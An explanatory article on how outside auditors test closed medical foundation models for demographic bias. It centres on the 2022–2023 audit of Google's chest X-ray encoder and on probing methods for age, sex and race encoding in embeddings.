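# Auditing closed medical foundation models for demographic bias from the outside

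## What is a closed medical foundation model, and what can an outside auditor see?

A medical foundation model is a large neural network trained on a broad collection of medical images, records or text, which hospitals and companies then adapt to many specific tasks, such as detecting fluid around the lungs or drafting a radiology report. It is closed if its developer lets outsiders query it but withholds its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Many developers also say little about their training data. An outside auditor, who might work for a university, a regulator or a hospital considering buying the model, has to judge it from its outputs. Auditing for demographic bias means finding out whether the model does worse for patients of some ages, sexes or races and, if possible, why.

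Most of the evidence on how to audit closed medical foundation models from the outside comes from medical imaging, and much of it comes from open models that researchers use as stand-ins for closed ones.

### From radiograph to prediction

A chest radiograph enters the model as a grid of pixels. The encoder, usually by far the largest part of an imaging model, turns that grid into a much shorter list of numbers called an embedding (or "features"). The individual numbers need not mean anything to a radiologist. In an example from FriendliAI's copy of the documentation for RAD-DINO, an open chest X-ray encoder from Microsoft, a radiograph of 2765 by 2505 pixels, almost seven million values, becomes 768 numbers.

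A disease prediction needs one more part, the head: a small classifier that someone trains on embeddings to predict a label such as pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The simplest head computes

s = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a score s between 0 and 1. For a 768-number embedding the head has 769 parameters to learn. Heads can also be deeper. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, trained one single-layer head and two others with three and five hidden layers on the same embeddings.

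To turn a score such as 0.37 into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, a cut-off above which the system labels a case positive. A cut-off that is the same for every patient group is called a shared threshold.

Training can happen at three points in this chain, and much of the argument about bias is about which one is responsible. The developer carries out the first, general stage, called pretraining. The review *Foundation models for radiology* (2025) explains that the network usually learns from the data itself, for instance by filling in masked parts of an image. It may also learn to give a radiograph an embedding that is similar to that of its own report and dissimilar to those of other patients' reports. None of these objectives includes the patient's sex or race, but anything visible that helps to fill in a gap or match a report can end up in the embedding.

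After pretraining, a hospital can leave the encoder frozen and train only a head, which takes little data. Glocker and colleagues cite earlier work in which 45 radiographs were enough to adapt a pretrained model into a tuberculosis detector no worse than radiologists. The hospital can also fine-tune the encoder, which means updating it for the task. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, while methods that need less computation, of which LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the best known, train only a small number. A frozen-feature audit leaves the encoder as the developer delivered it and trains only heads or other small classifiers on its embeddings, while a fine-tuning audit tests the model after some or all of the encoder's parameters have changed.

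### Counting errors

Suppose a model screens two groups of 500 patients for pleural effusion, using the same threshold for everyone. In each group, 100 patients have the condition. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, called positive | 84 | 76 |
| Diseased, called healthy | 16 | 24 |
| Healthy, called positive | 96 | 64 |
| Healthy, called healthy | 304 | 336 |
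| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Youden's J (TPR − FPR) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The TPR, or sensitivity, is the share of diseased patients whom the model calls positive, and the FPR is the share of healthy patients whom it calls positive. Youden's J is the TPR minus the FPR, so a useless model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Underdiagnosis, shown in the second row, means calling a diseased patient healthy. Group B has 1.5 times as many underdiagnosed patients as group A, but J is identical because group B also gets fewer false alarms. A subgroup gap, which is a difference in performance between patient groups, can therefore be large on one measure and zero on another.

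The threshold in this example gives an FPR of 0.20 over both groups together, the same target Glocker and colleagues used to set their threshold. A different threshold would change every number in the table. AUROC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, and chance performance gives 0.5. If every score in group B were slightly lower by the same amount, for diseased and healthy patients alike, both groups would have the same AUROC, but the shared threshold would still miss more disease in group B.

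Error rates in chest X-ray studies are easy to misread because the studies often test a label called "no finding", for which a "positive" is a healthy patient. Underdiagnosis appears as a high false positive rate for this label, but as a low true positive rate for a disease label.

### Three things "biased" can mean

People who call a medical model biased may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

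Demographic bias may refer to demographic encoding, the degree to which age, sex or race can be predicted from a model's embeddings. Auditors usually measure this with a probe, a simple classifier they train to predict the attribute from the embeddings.

Disease predictions may depend on the demographic information in a model's embeddings. An auditor can test for this with concept erasure, which means removing the directions in the embeddings that predict an attribute such as sex and measuring how much worse the disease predictions get. One worrying kind of dependence is a shortcut, a rule that uses an attribute because it correlates with the label in the training data rather than because it indicates the disease.

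Or they may mean that groups receive unequal performance, which is a matter of counting errors as in the table above.

An embedding can encode sex without the head's score depending on it. In the formula for the simple head, if sex corresponds to one direction in the embedding and the weights w have no component along that direction, the score stays the same however strongly the embedding encodes sex. Dependence doesn't always produce a performance gap either. A head might use age because a disease is more common in older people, and still be about equally accurate for old and young. A gap can also appear without dependence, for example if one group's images are noisier or its diagnoses less reliable. Glocker and colleagues allow for this by treating differences in the features as a reason to measure performance, without assuming that the differences do harm.

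### Levels of access

The access a developer grants determines which of these claims an auditor can test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Krueger, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor sends queries and observes outputs, from white-box access to a system's weights, activations and gradients. A level in between is useful for medical models because several developers have sold or lent embeddings without releasing the encoder. With score-only access, the auditor receives final scores or text answers. With feature access, the auditor receives embeddings, with or without those outputs. With weight access, the auditor holds the parameters and is free to retrain them.

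| What the auditor wants to compute | Score-only access | Feature access | Weight access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates and subgroup gaps | Yes, for tasks the product performs | Yes, for heads the auditor trains | Yes, for heads and fine-tuned versions |
| AUROC by group | If the output is a numerical score | Yes | Yes |
| Change in output when the auditor edits the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How well a probe predicts age, sex or race | No | Yes, from the embeddings supplied | Yes, from any layer |
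| Disease prediction after concept erasure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of fine-tuning the encoder | Only through a service the developer runs | Only through a service the developer runs | Yes |
| Gradients (how each parameter or pixel affects the output) | No | No | Yes |
| Who was in the pretraining data | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly |

Nearly every row also needs a test set with both diagnoses and demographics, which the developer can't supply. Such test sets can be hard to find. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2025) catalogues public imaging datasets. In its catalogue, the chest X-ray collections CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR record age, sex and race. PadChest and NIH-CXR14 record only age and sex, and EyePACS, a large set of retinal photographs, records none of the three.

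The last row of the table is the same in every column because access to a model is separate from knowledge of its pretraining data. Casper and colleagues classify access to training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. A developer can publish every parameter without disclosing whose images the model was trained on. It could also, in principle, disclose whose images it used and withhold the parameters.

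### Which models are closed in late 2026

General assistants are at the score-only end, since the user gets only text. OpenAI announced a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026 and began opening it to American adults in July, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). An auditor also has to work out which model wrote the text, because two people who ask ChatGPT the same question on the same day may be testing different models. OpenAI released one model for free users in March 2026 and a better one in May, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported that paying users could choose an even stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

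CxrReportGen Premium, which drafts chest X-ray reports, also returns text, along with boxes that mark where each finding is. Microsoft's *Health and Life Sciences AI Frontiers* describes it as closed-weight and says it combines an image encoder named BiomedCLIP with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. The model card, Microsoft's *CxrReportGen-Premium*, instead gives the base as Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a general vision-and-language model. Without the weights, an outsider can't easily determine which description is correct. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune the model with LoRA, so an auditor could compare its reports before and after fine-tuning without seeing an embedding.

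Epic, whose software many hospitals use for patient records, offers a different sort of score-only model. Curiosity reads a patient's history as a sequence of coded events and simulates what may come next. The methods paper, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), where the model is called Comet, describes a dataset of 118 million patients, with 90% of them used for training. Each history begins with tokens for sex, race and age, so an auditor doesn't need a probe to learn whether the model has this information. The paper doesn't establish whether the predictions depend on race or are equally good for everyone, because its evaluations were aggregate and it left performance within subpopulations to future work. Few outsiders can do that work. According to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026), the company opened the model in February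 2026 to researchers in the community around Cosmos, its pooled records database. Direct access to the database is limited to approved people at participating organisations and can't be bought, according to Epic's *About Cosmos*.

MedImageInsight Premium is the clearest current case of feature access. Microsoft put this encoder for nine kinds of medical image into private preview in June 2026. Customers send images and receive embeddings. They can pay to fine-tune the model, but only inside Microsoft's cloud, and the weights stay there. At the planned price of $0.67 per thousand images, embedding the 127,118 CheXpert radiographs in the study by Glocker and colleagues would cost about $86, so cost is hardly an obstacle. Getting into the preview is harder, because Microsoft has aimed it at design partners and software vendors.

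Microsoft also describes the Premium encoder as "continuously retrained", so an audit holds for the version behind the endpoint on the day of the test and may not hold for the next one. Microsoft also has an open version, which its *MedImageInsight* card describes as a static model under the permissive MIT licence. The two share an architecture, with 360 million parameters in the image encoder, and an auditor could do everything in the weight-access column to the open version. But Microsoft trained the Premium weights further on data it describes only as "enterprise-grade", and it reports that they score 7 to 15% better on benchmarks. A bias finding on the open model is therefore a good reason to test the closed one for the same bias, but it doesn't show that the closed one has it.

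Access to model weights is fairly common, sometimes with conditions. Aignostics pretrained *RudolfV 2*, a 2026 pathology encoder, on 300,000 tissue slides. Applicants can download it only if they have an academic or non-profit email address and the company approves their request, and they may use it only for academic research. A university auditor may well qualify, but the licence would not cover a hospital that wants to check the model before clinical use.

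Google lists most of its health models as open, including MedGemma (images and text) and Path Foundation (pathology slides). Two older ones, CT Foundation and Med-Gemini, have closed weights. Google has also shut down the research endpoints that let outsiders query some of its models, so auditors now seem to have no access to CT Foundation.

CXR Foundation, Google's chest X-ray encoder, is on the open side of that list, but it shows that a model with open weights can come with little information about its training data. Google's documentation names three training sets: the public MIMIC-CXR and two private sets, one from a medical centre in Illinois and one from five hospitals in India. The private sets account for nearly three quarters of the images. The documentation doesn't break down any of the sets by age, sex or race. The total is also unclear, because Google gives it as 821,544 radiographs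 but the three sets add up to 893,588. The documentation is still useful, because an auditor who knows that MIMIC-CXR was in the training data will want to test on something else.

Google did not release the model's weights until November 2024 (Healthcare Brew, 2024). When Glocker and colleagues studied an earlier version in 2022, they could only send it images and get features back. MedImageInsight Premium customers have roughly the same access today.

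## What did the audit of Google's closed chest X-ray model find?

Google released CXR Foundation in July 2022, with feature access only, and four researchers at Imperial College London audited it the same year. In the first version of their paper, *Risk of Bias in Chest X-ray Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the model's embeddings of X-rays from patients of different sexes and races and warned that the differences might lead to unequal performance. In the version published in a radiology journal in September 2023, Glocker and colleagues also measured performance and concluded that the model "may be unsafe for clinical applications". Google has since moved to newer versions of the encoder, so the audit is now historical, but people still cite its numbers.

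### How Google trained the encoder

*Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (Uddin and Sellergren, 2022) reports that Google pretrained the encoder first on generic images and then on chest radiographs from Northwestern Medicine in the US and Apollo Hospitals in India. The second stage used supervised contrastive learning. Software labelled each radiograph normal or abnormal based on the radiologist's report, with some mistakes. Training then pulled together the embeddings of radiographs with the same label and pushed apart those with different labels.

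Chen, Nabulsi and colleagues (2022), in *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data*, put the number of chest radiographs at 821,544. According to Glocker and colleagues, more than 700,000 of them came from India. The encoder was meant to save hospitals from having to label large datasets. On most of the ten prediction tasks Chen and colleagues tried, it reduced the number of labelled radiographs needed, in the best case by a factor of 688, compared with starting from a network trained on non-medical images.

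### Comparing the embeddings

The Imperial team ran the encoder on CheXpert, a public collection of radiographs from 2002 to 2017. They used 127,118 radiographs from 42,884 patients: 76,205 for training, 12,673 for validation and 38,240 for testing.

The racial groups in the test set differed in size, age and disease rates. Only 7% of the scans came from Black patients, who were on average seven years younger than White patients. Their scans showed pleural effusion less often (33% against 41%) and cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, more often (21% against 12%). A raw comparison would have mixed the effects of race with those of age and illness, so the team resampled the test set, drawing scans with replacement until the racial groups were the same size and similar in age and in how common each disease was.

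They then ran the scans through Google's encoder and a baseline encoder, DenseNet-121, a widely used image network. The team had pretrained the baseline on natural images and then trained it on CheXpert to detect disease.

An embedding has too many numbers to compare one at a time, so the team used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction is called a mode, and every scan gets a score on each mode. If an encoder has learned to detect disease, the first few modes should separate sick patients from healthy ones. The team wanted to know whether those modes also separated men from women, or one race from another.

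For this analysis, the team drew 1,000 samples from each racial group. They describe these as 3,000 patients, but the test set contained only 879 Black patients, so some patients must appear more than once. The team repeated the analysis with one scan per patient and reached the same conclusions.

To compare two groups on one mode they used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F_A(x) be the share of group A with a score of x or less, and F_B(x) the same for group B. The test statistic is

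D = max |F_A(x) − F_B(x)|

or the widest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The p value is the probability of a D at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. Someone who runs many such tests will get some small p values by luck, so the team applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results and stays valid when the tests are correlated.

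The first three modes captured disease in both encoders, because scans with pleural effusion scored differently on them from scans with no finding. The corrected p values for the demographic comparisons on those modes were as follows.

| Groups compared | Baseline: modes 1, 2, 3 | Google's encoder: modes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male | >0.99, 0.26, >0.99 | <0.001, 0.0013, <0.001 |
| Asian and Black | 0.021, <0.001, 0.29 | <0.001, <0.001, <0.001 |
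| Black and White | 0.40, <0.001, >0.99 | <0.001, 0.0044, >0.99 |
| White and Asian | >0.99, >0.99, 0.025 | 0.96, 0.0013, <0.001 |

Ten of the twelve comparisons are significant at the 0.05 level for Google's encoder, compared with four for the baseline. The contrast is clearest for sex, where all three comparisons are significant for Google's encoder and none are for the baseline.

Readers can learn little from these counts about the size of the differences. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, a D of only about 0.06 gives an uncorrected p value of 0.05. For two bell curves of the same width, that is a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations, and guessing a patient's group from that score would give an AUROC of about 0.54. The correction requires a somewhat larger D, and a p value below 0.001 implies a larger shift than that. Both encoders processed the same scans, so it's fair to read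 the smaller p values as larger shifts. But the team published no values of D, so the difference between the encoders behind "ten against four" could be big or modest.

The baseline may still encode sex. Its first four modes account for 53% of the variation in its embeddings, and sex could be easy to read from the other 47%. The first four modes of Google's encoder account for 37%. (The article gives these totals for the first three modes, but its table puts three modes at 48% and 33%.) Glocker and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that Google's embeddings hold more information unrelated to disease. That seems right and is roughly to be expected, since Google's encoder was built for many tasks and the baseline was trained only to detect the diseases labelled in CheXpert.

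### Counting errors by group

The first version of the audit examined only the embeddings. For the journal version, the team trained a linear head and two deeper ones on Google's embeddings, using the CheXpert training set. They set each model's threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 0.20, then compared each group's Youden's J with the model's own average over five groups (White, Asian, Black, female and male).

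The abstract gives results for two labels. On "no finding", J for women was 6.8% to 7.8% below average, depending on the head. On pleural effusion, J for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below average. The abstract doesn't give the matching figures for the baseline, but they can be calculated from the supplementary tables and are in the first and sixth rows below.

| | Baseline | Linear head | 3 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers |
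|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding": women's J against average | −3.0% | −6.8% | −7.8% | −7.3% |
| TPR, women | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| TPR, men | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, women | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, men | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Pleural effusion: Black patients' J against average | −4.6% | −11.6% | −10.7% | −11.1% |
| TPR, Black patients | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
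| TPR, White patients | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| AUROC, Black patients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AUROC, White patients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

So the baseline has both gaps too, at a bit less than half the size.

The effusion result is more worrying. The linear head missed 38 out of 100 Black patients with an effusion and 27 out of 100 White patients with one, while the baseline missed 28 and 22, respectively. Black patients also had fewer false alarms than White patients with every model, which suggests that their scores were generally lower and that the shared threshold accounts for some of the gap.

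The result for women is easier to misread, because a low TPR on "no finding" means many false alarms. The linear head wrongly flagged 24% of women with no finding and 18% of men with no finding. The more dangerous error, calling a sick patient's radiograph clear, happened about as often in women as in men. The linear head made this error for 21% of sick women and 19% of sick men, and each of the deeper heads made it for 20% of both. False alarms are also harmful, but it would be mostly wrong to read "7% worse for women" as meaning that the model overlooked more disease in women.

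The disparities look smaller when measured by AUROC. On "no finding", AUROC was 0.02 lower for women than for men with both the baseline and all three heads. Across the four labels the team tested, the widest AUROC gap between any two groups was 0.02 or 0.03 for the baseline and between 0.01 and 0.05 for the heads. J depends on the threshold and AUROC doesn't, so both sets of numbers can be correct. A hospital has to pick a threshold, and the TPR at that threshold is what affects its patients. Glocker and colleagues also write that the AUROC results show larger disparities for Google's encoder, but to two decimal places that holds for pleural effusion and only in some comparisons for the other labels.

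On cardiomegaly, no two racial groups differed in J by more than 0.02 with any of the heads. On pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the ranking reversed. Black patients had the highest J of the three racial groups with every model and White patients the lowest, and with the linear head White patients' J was almost 10% below average. The model therefore did worse for Black patients on only one of the three diseases tested, but that disease is by far the most common of the three in CheXpert.

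The published confidence intervals for Black patients also look too narrow. The test set had 146 scans of Black patients with pneumothorax, and the linear head's TPR on them was 0.69. If those cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval should run from about 0.61 to 0.77, but the published one runs from 0.66 to 0.71. The intervals for White patients, who had plenty of scans, are about as wide as they should be. The resampling probably repeated the scans of the smaller groups many times, and the team's method then counted each copy as a new case. For pleural effusion, there were 897 scans of Black patients, so the TPR of 0.62 should have a margin of about 0.03 either way, but the published margin is 0.01. An 11-point gap between Black and White patients is still clear with the wider margin, but the claim that Google's encoder widened the gap from 6 points to 11 is less certain.

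### What the baseline can and can't explain

Even if the gap did widen, the baseline isn't suited to testing whether something in Google's pretraining made the model less fair, because it differs from Google's model in almost every respect. The encoder's architecture, given in *Health AI Developer Foundations* (Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, 2024), is another difference.

| | Baseline | Google's model with a head |
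|---|---|---|
| Encoder | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-L2 |
| Chest radiographs the encoder learned from | 76,205 from CheXpert | 821,544 from India and the US |
| What it learned to do with them | Predict CheXpert's disease labels | Separate normal from abnormal |
| Parts trained on CheXpert | Everything | The head only |

The team tuned the baseline's whole encoder to the same data source, patient population and labels they used for testing. Google's encoder was frozen, with only what it had learned from other data. A frozen encoder could easily lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, and lose more of it for some groups than for others, even if its pretraining data had been perfectly balanced. Glocker and colleagues accept that freezing may explain part of what they saw.

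The auditors couldn't unfreeze Google's encoder without its weights. But an auditor with only feature access could build a fairer comparison by training an encoder on another hospital's radiographs, freezing it, and fitting the same heads to its embeddings. If the effusion gap were just as wide with that encoder, Google's pretraining would seem a much less likely cause.

The training objective could well be why the heads did worse on specific diseases for everyone. In the supplementary tables, average J was only 1% to 4% below the baseline on "no finding", but 11% to 12% below it on pleural effusion, 15% to 16% on pneumothorax and 19% to 23% on cardiomegaly. "No finding" is nearly the same as the normal-or-abnormal label on which Google trained the encoder. That objective gave the encoder no reason to separate one disease from another. An enlarged heart and a collapsed lung both count as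 abnormal, so training pulled their embeddings together. It is unclear whether the objective also explains why performance on pleural effusion fell more for Black patients than for others.

Glocker and colleagues suggest a different cause: the large share of Indian radiographs may have contributed to the racial differences. The evidence for this is thin. Asian patients had the highest J on pleural effusion with all three heads, as one might expect if Indian data favoured them, but they also had the highest J with the baseline, which was not trained on any Indian radiographs. The size of the Indian share is also uncertain. The documentation for a later version, Google's *CXR Foundation*, lists 485,082 images from India, although it gives the same overall total as the 2022 work.

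The team acknowledged most of this. They listed as limitations that they studied one model trained in one way and knew too little about its training data to trace the origin of the biases. They proposed controlled simulations in which researchers inject one kind of bias at a time. They also expected to find similar biases in encoders trained without labels, because such training groups together images that look alike, and men's and women's chests look different.

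Google built the encoder for people with few labelled radiographs, but the audit used 76,205 for both models. The audit's results suggest that a hospital with that many labels would do better to train its own DenseNet. A hospital with only 500 can't learn much from the comparison, because a DenseNet trained on so few would be much weaker, and the team didn't test how large its subgroup gaps would be.

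### How people received it

The journal ran a commentary by Czum and Parr in the same issue. In *AI Chest X-Ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias*, a news item from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, Glocker said that "dataset size alone does not guarantee a better or fairer model". In the audit, a model with more pretraining data did worse than one with less, but the models differed in so many other ways that the audit can't isolate the effect of size.

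A trade report, AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias*, described the percentage drops as relative to the reference model, but they are relative to each model's own average. J for Black patients on pleural effusion was 17% to 19% lower than the reference model's, so the mistake made Google's model sound better than it was. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, reports the protocol and the numbers correctly but presents them as an example of bias that AI systems inherit from imbalanced training data. That may be the cause, but the audit can't show it, as Glocker and colleagues acknowledged.

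Google doesn't appear to have replied to the audit directly. The 2024 report by Kiraly and colleagues at Google doesn't cite it. They keep the original encoder for "legacy support and comparison purposes" and recommend newer ones. On bias, they cite an article in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Google researchers and others, and conclude from it that developers must rigorously evaluate the final, task-specific model wherever its encoder came from. They add that tuning on local data is probably essential for good performance.

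It's a reasonable position, and the second half of the audit is an evaluation of that kind. But it leaves the evaluation to the customer, and in 2022 a customer who found a gap could change only the head. All three heads in the audit had similar gaps, so using a deeper head didn't fix the problem. Google's reporting is also uneven. Kiraly and colleagues mention a subgroup analysis of its skin encoder that found no statistically significant differences across skin types, but they give only average performance for the chest X-ray encoders.

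The warning about clinical safety was about possible future uses. Google allowed only research on its endpoint, with de-identified images. *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)*, a summary by Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2025) for RSNA's online atlas, lists clinical decision support as an excluded use. It also notes that the scans came from a mix of camera positions. The resampling balanced race, age and disease but not camera position, which often depends on how ill a patient is, so camera position could also explain some of the differences between groups.

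No one seems to have repeated the audit on the same encoder. Audits of other chest X-ray models have given mixed support to its findings. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* tests six models, trained by matching images to text, on three datasets. Sensitive attributes could be predicted from the models' embeddings, much as Glocker and colleagues would have expected, but performance was fairly even across sex and race. The clear gaps were between age groups. Glocker and colleagues balanced their test sets for age and published no error rates by age, so Google's encoder may have had an age gap that they didn't report.

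## How do auditors measure whether a model encodes age, sex or race?

Principal component analysis, which Glocker and colleagues used on Google's encoder, can miss an attribute that slightly changes many of the numbers in an embedding. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, plots of the first two components showed no clear separation by sex for MedImageInsight, the open version of the encoder Microsoft now sells. A probe trained on the full embeddings still distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.98.

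Almost all the probes described below ran on open models. The same method would work on a closed model's embeddings, but the results apply only to the models tested.

### Training a linear probe

The auditor starts with images from patients whose age, sex and race are on record, and runs each image through the frozen encoder to get its embedding. The auditor then splits the data into training and test sets by patient rather than by image, because many patients have several images. If one of a woman's radiographs is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can get the second one right just because the two embeddings are nearly the same.

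For recorded sex, the usual probe is logistic regression:

p = σ(v · z + c)

This has the same form as the simplest disease head, but p is the estimated probability that the patient is female. Training chooses the weights v and the constant c that minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ [a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)]

where a is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the sum runs over the n training images. L is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong answer. The auditor then computes p for the test patients and works out the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random woman gets a higher p than a random man. For race, auditors usually compute an AUROC for each category against all the others and take the average. They either sort age into bands and do the same, or predict it in years and report R², the share of the variation in age that the predictions account for.

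Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, did this for 15,000 CheXpert patients and three frozen encoders.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific images and their captions | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest radiographs, including CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

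### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe can find an attribute only if the attribute lines up with a single direction in the embedding. Suppose a two-number embedding is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for women and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for men, with all four pairs equally common. The embedding determines sex completely, but every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a more flexible probe. With one hidden layer, it computes

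p = σ(u · g(Wz + b) + c)

where W, b, u and c are parameters to learn and g replaces negative values with zero. Two hidden units solve the example. One outputs z₁ + z₂ when that is positive, the other outputs −(z₁ + z₂) when that is positive, and their sum is 2 for every woman and 0 for every man.

In some real models, the result seems to depend on the type of probe. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, a linear probe on an encoder called MedCLIP predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.59, while an MLP reached 0.94. For race, the linear probe scored 0.45 on another encoder, BioViL, and the MLP scored 0.70. A score below 0.5 suggests that the linear probe trained badly, so the MLP's flexibility may not account for all of that improvement. On MedImageInsight, the two probes predicted sex almost equally well, with 0.98 for the linear probe and 0.97 for the MLP.

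An auditor who tried only linear probes would have thought MedCLIP held almost no information about sex. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) demonstrates this limitation of linear probes more deliberately, using concept erasure to remove the linear traces of age from several encoders' embeddings. Linear probes then scored between 0.44 and 0.49 at identifying patients aged 60 or over, but an MLP still scored between 0.60 and 0.80. Even a low MLP score doesn't prove the information is absent, since a larger probe, or one trained on more patients, might find what it missed.

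### Controls that give a score meaning

A high score can also mislead, because a flexible probe with enough data may learn a task largely by itself, so that its accuracy reveals little about the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this while studying language models. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

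A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task, which tested grammar, and 71.2% on the control task, which tested memorisation. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was no better at grammar but much better at memorising. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units lowered its control score to 80.6% but barely changed its real score, which was 97.2%.

Some researchers dispute selectivity as a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a trivial memorization exercise that does not resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe did well enough on the control task to appear the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that embeddings cannot help a probe predict random labels.

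The nearest medical equivalent is to shuffle the sex labels among patients and retrain the probe. Words recur between the training and test sets, but patients don't if the auditor has split the data properly, so even a probe that memorises well should score about 0.5 on the shuffled labels. If it scores higher, some patients are probably in both sets, which makes shuffling a quick check for leaks. To measure memorising instead, the auditor would have to attach the random labels to something that does recur, such as the scanner.

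Another control repeats the probe on an untrained encoder with random weights, to check whether pretraining created the signal. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) did this for brain MRI and also probed the raw scan, shrunk to a grid of 12 by 12 by 12 values. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes for the scanning site scored 0.95 with an encoder pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, 0.96 with the untrained encoder and 0.95 with the shrunken scan. Pretraining evidently hadn't created the site signal.

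Rahbar also compared two pretrained encoders with the untrained one on sex, age and autism diagnosis, at five depths in the network. The pretrained encoder scored at least 0.05 higher in one of the 30 comparisons and at least 0.05 lower in nine. All the encoders did poorly on these attributes, so the comparison might have missed a real benefit of pretraining. With a single split into training and test patients, instead of an average over 50 splits, pretraining would have looked better in five comparisons.

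An outside auditor can't reset a closed encoder's weights, but can build an untrained copy if the developer has published the architecture. Probing the raw image requires no access to the model.

A general-purpose encoder is easier to obtain. Askari and Golnari used DINOv2, which outscored BiomedCLIP on all three attributes and came within 0.02 of RAD-DINO on race. If a closed chest X-ray encoder scored 0.78 for race on the same patients, it would be hard to attribute that score to the developer's choice of medical data.

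Finally, an auditor can leave out the image and train a probe on acquisition data alone, such as the scanner model and its settings. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, found that an embedding made only from such settings predicted the volume inside a person's skull with an R² of 0.74. They attribute this to different populations being scanned with different protocols. An R² of 0.74 is high for that explanation alone, and staff may also adjust some settings to the patient's size. Either way, a probe that predicts anatomy from an embedding may not be relying on anatomy shown in the image.

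### A probe against three radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared a probe with radiologists at identifying sex, age group and race from chest radiographs. They probed CheXzero, an open encoder trained to match chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR to their reports. They selected 480 MIMIC-CXR radiographs, balanced by sex, age group and race, and fitted logistic regression to the output of the frozen model's second-to-last layer. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging chose a sex, age group and race for each of the same radiographs.

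| Group | Probe's AUROC | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.92 | Fairly good at sex |
| Aged 18 to 40 | 0.94 | Much weaker on age than on sex |
| Black | 0.78 | Barely better than guessing on race |
| Black and female | 0.83 | Weak on sex and race combined |

The comparison is a bit unfair to the radiologists, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and they had no practice at the task. The probe could also give a graded score, which usually helps AUROC, while the radiologists had to pick one category. The published 95% intervals also look too narrow. For Black patients the interval is 0.77 to 0.78, but with 120 Black patients among the 480, about 0.73 to 0.83 would be more realistic. The gap on race is wide enough to remain after allowing for these problems.

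The exact scores are less certain. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* also tests CheXzero on MIMIC-CXR, but its linear probe scored only 0.75 for sex and 0.66 for race. The choice of layer, the balanced sample and the way each team trained its probe could all have contributed to the difference.

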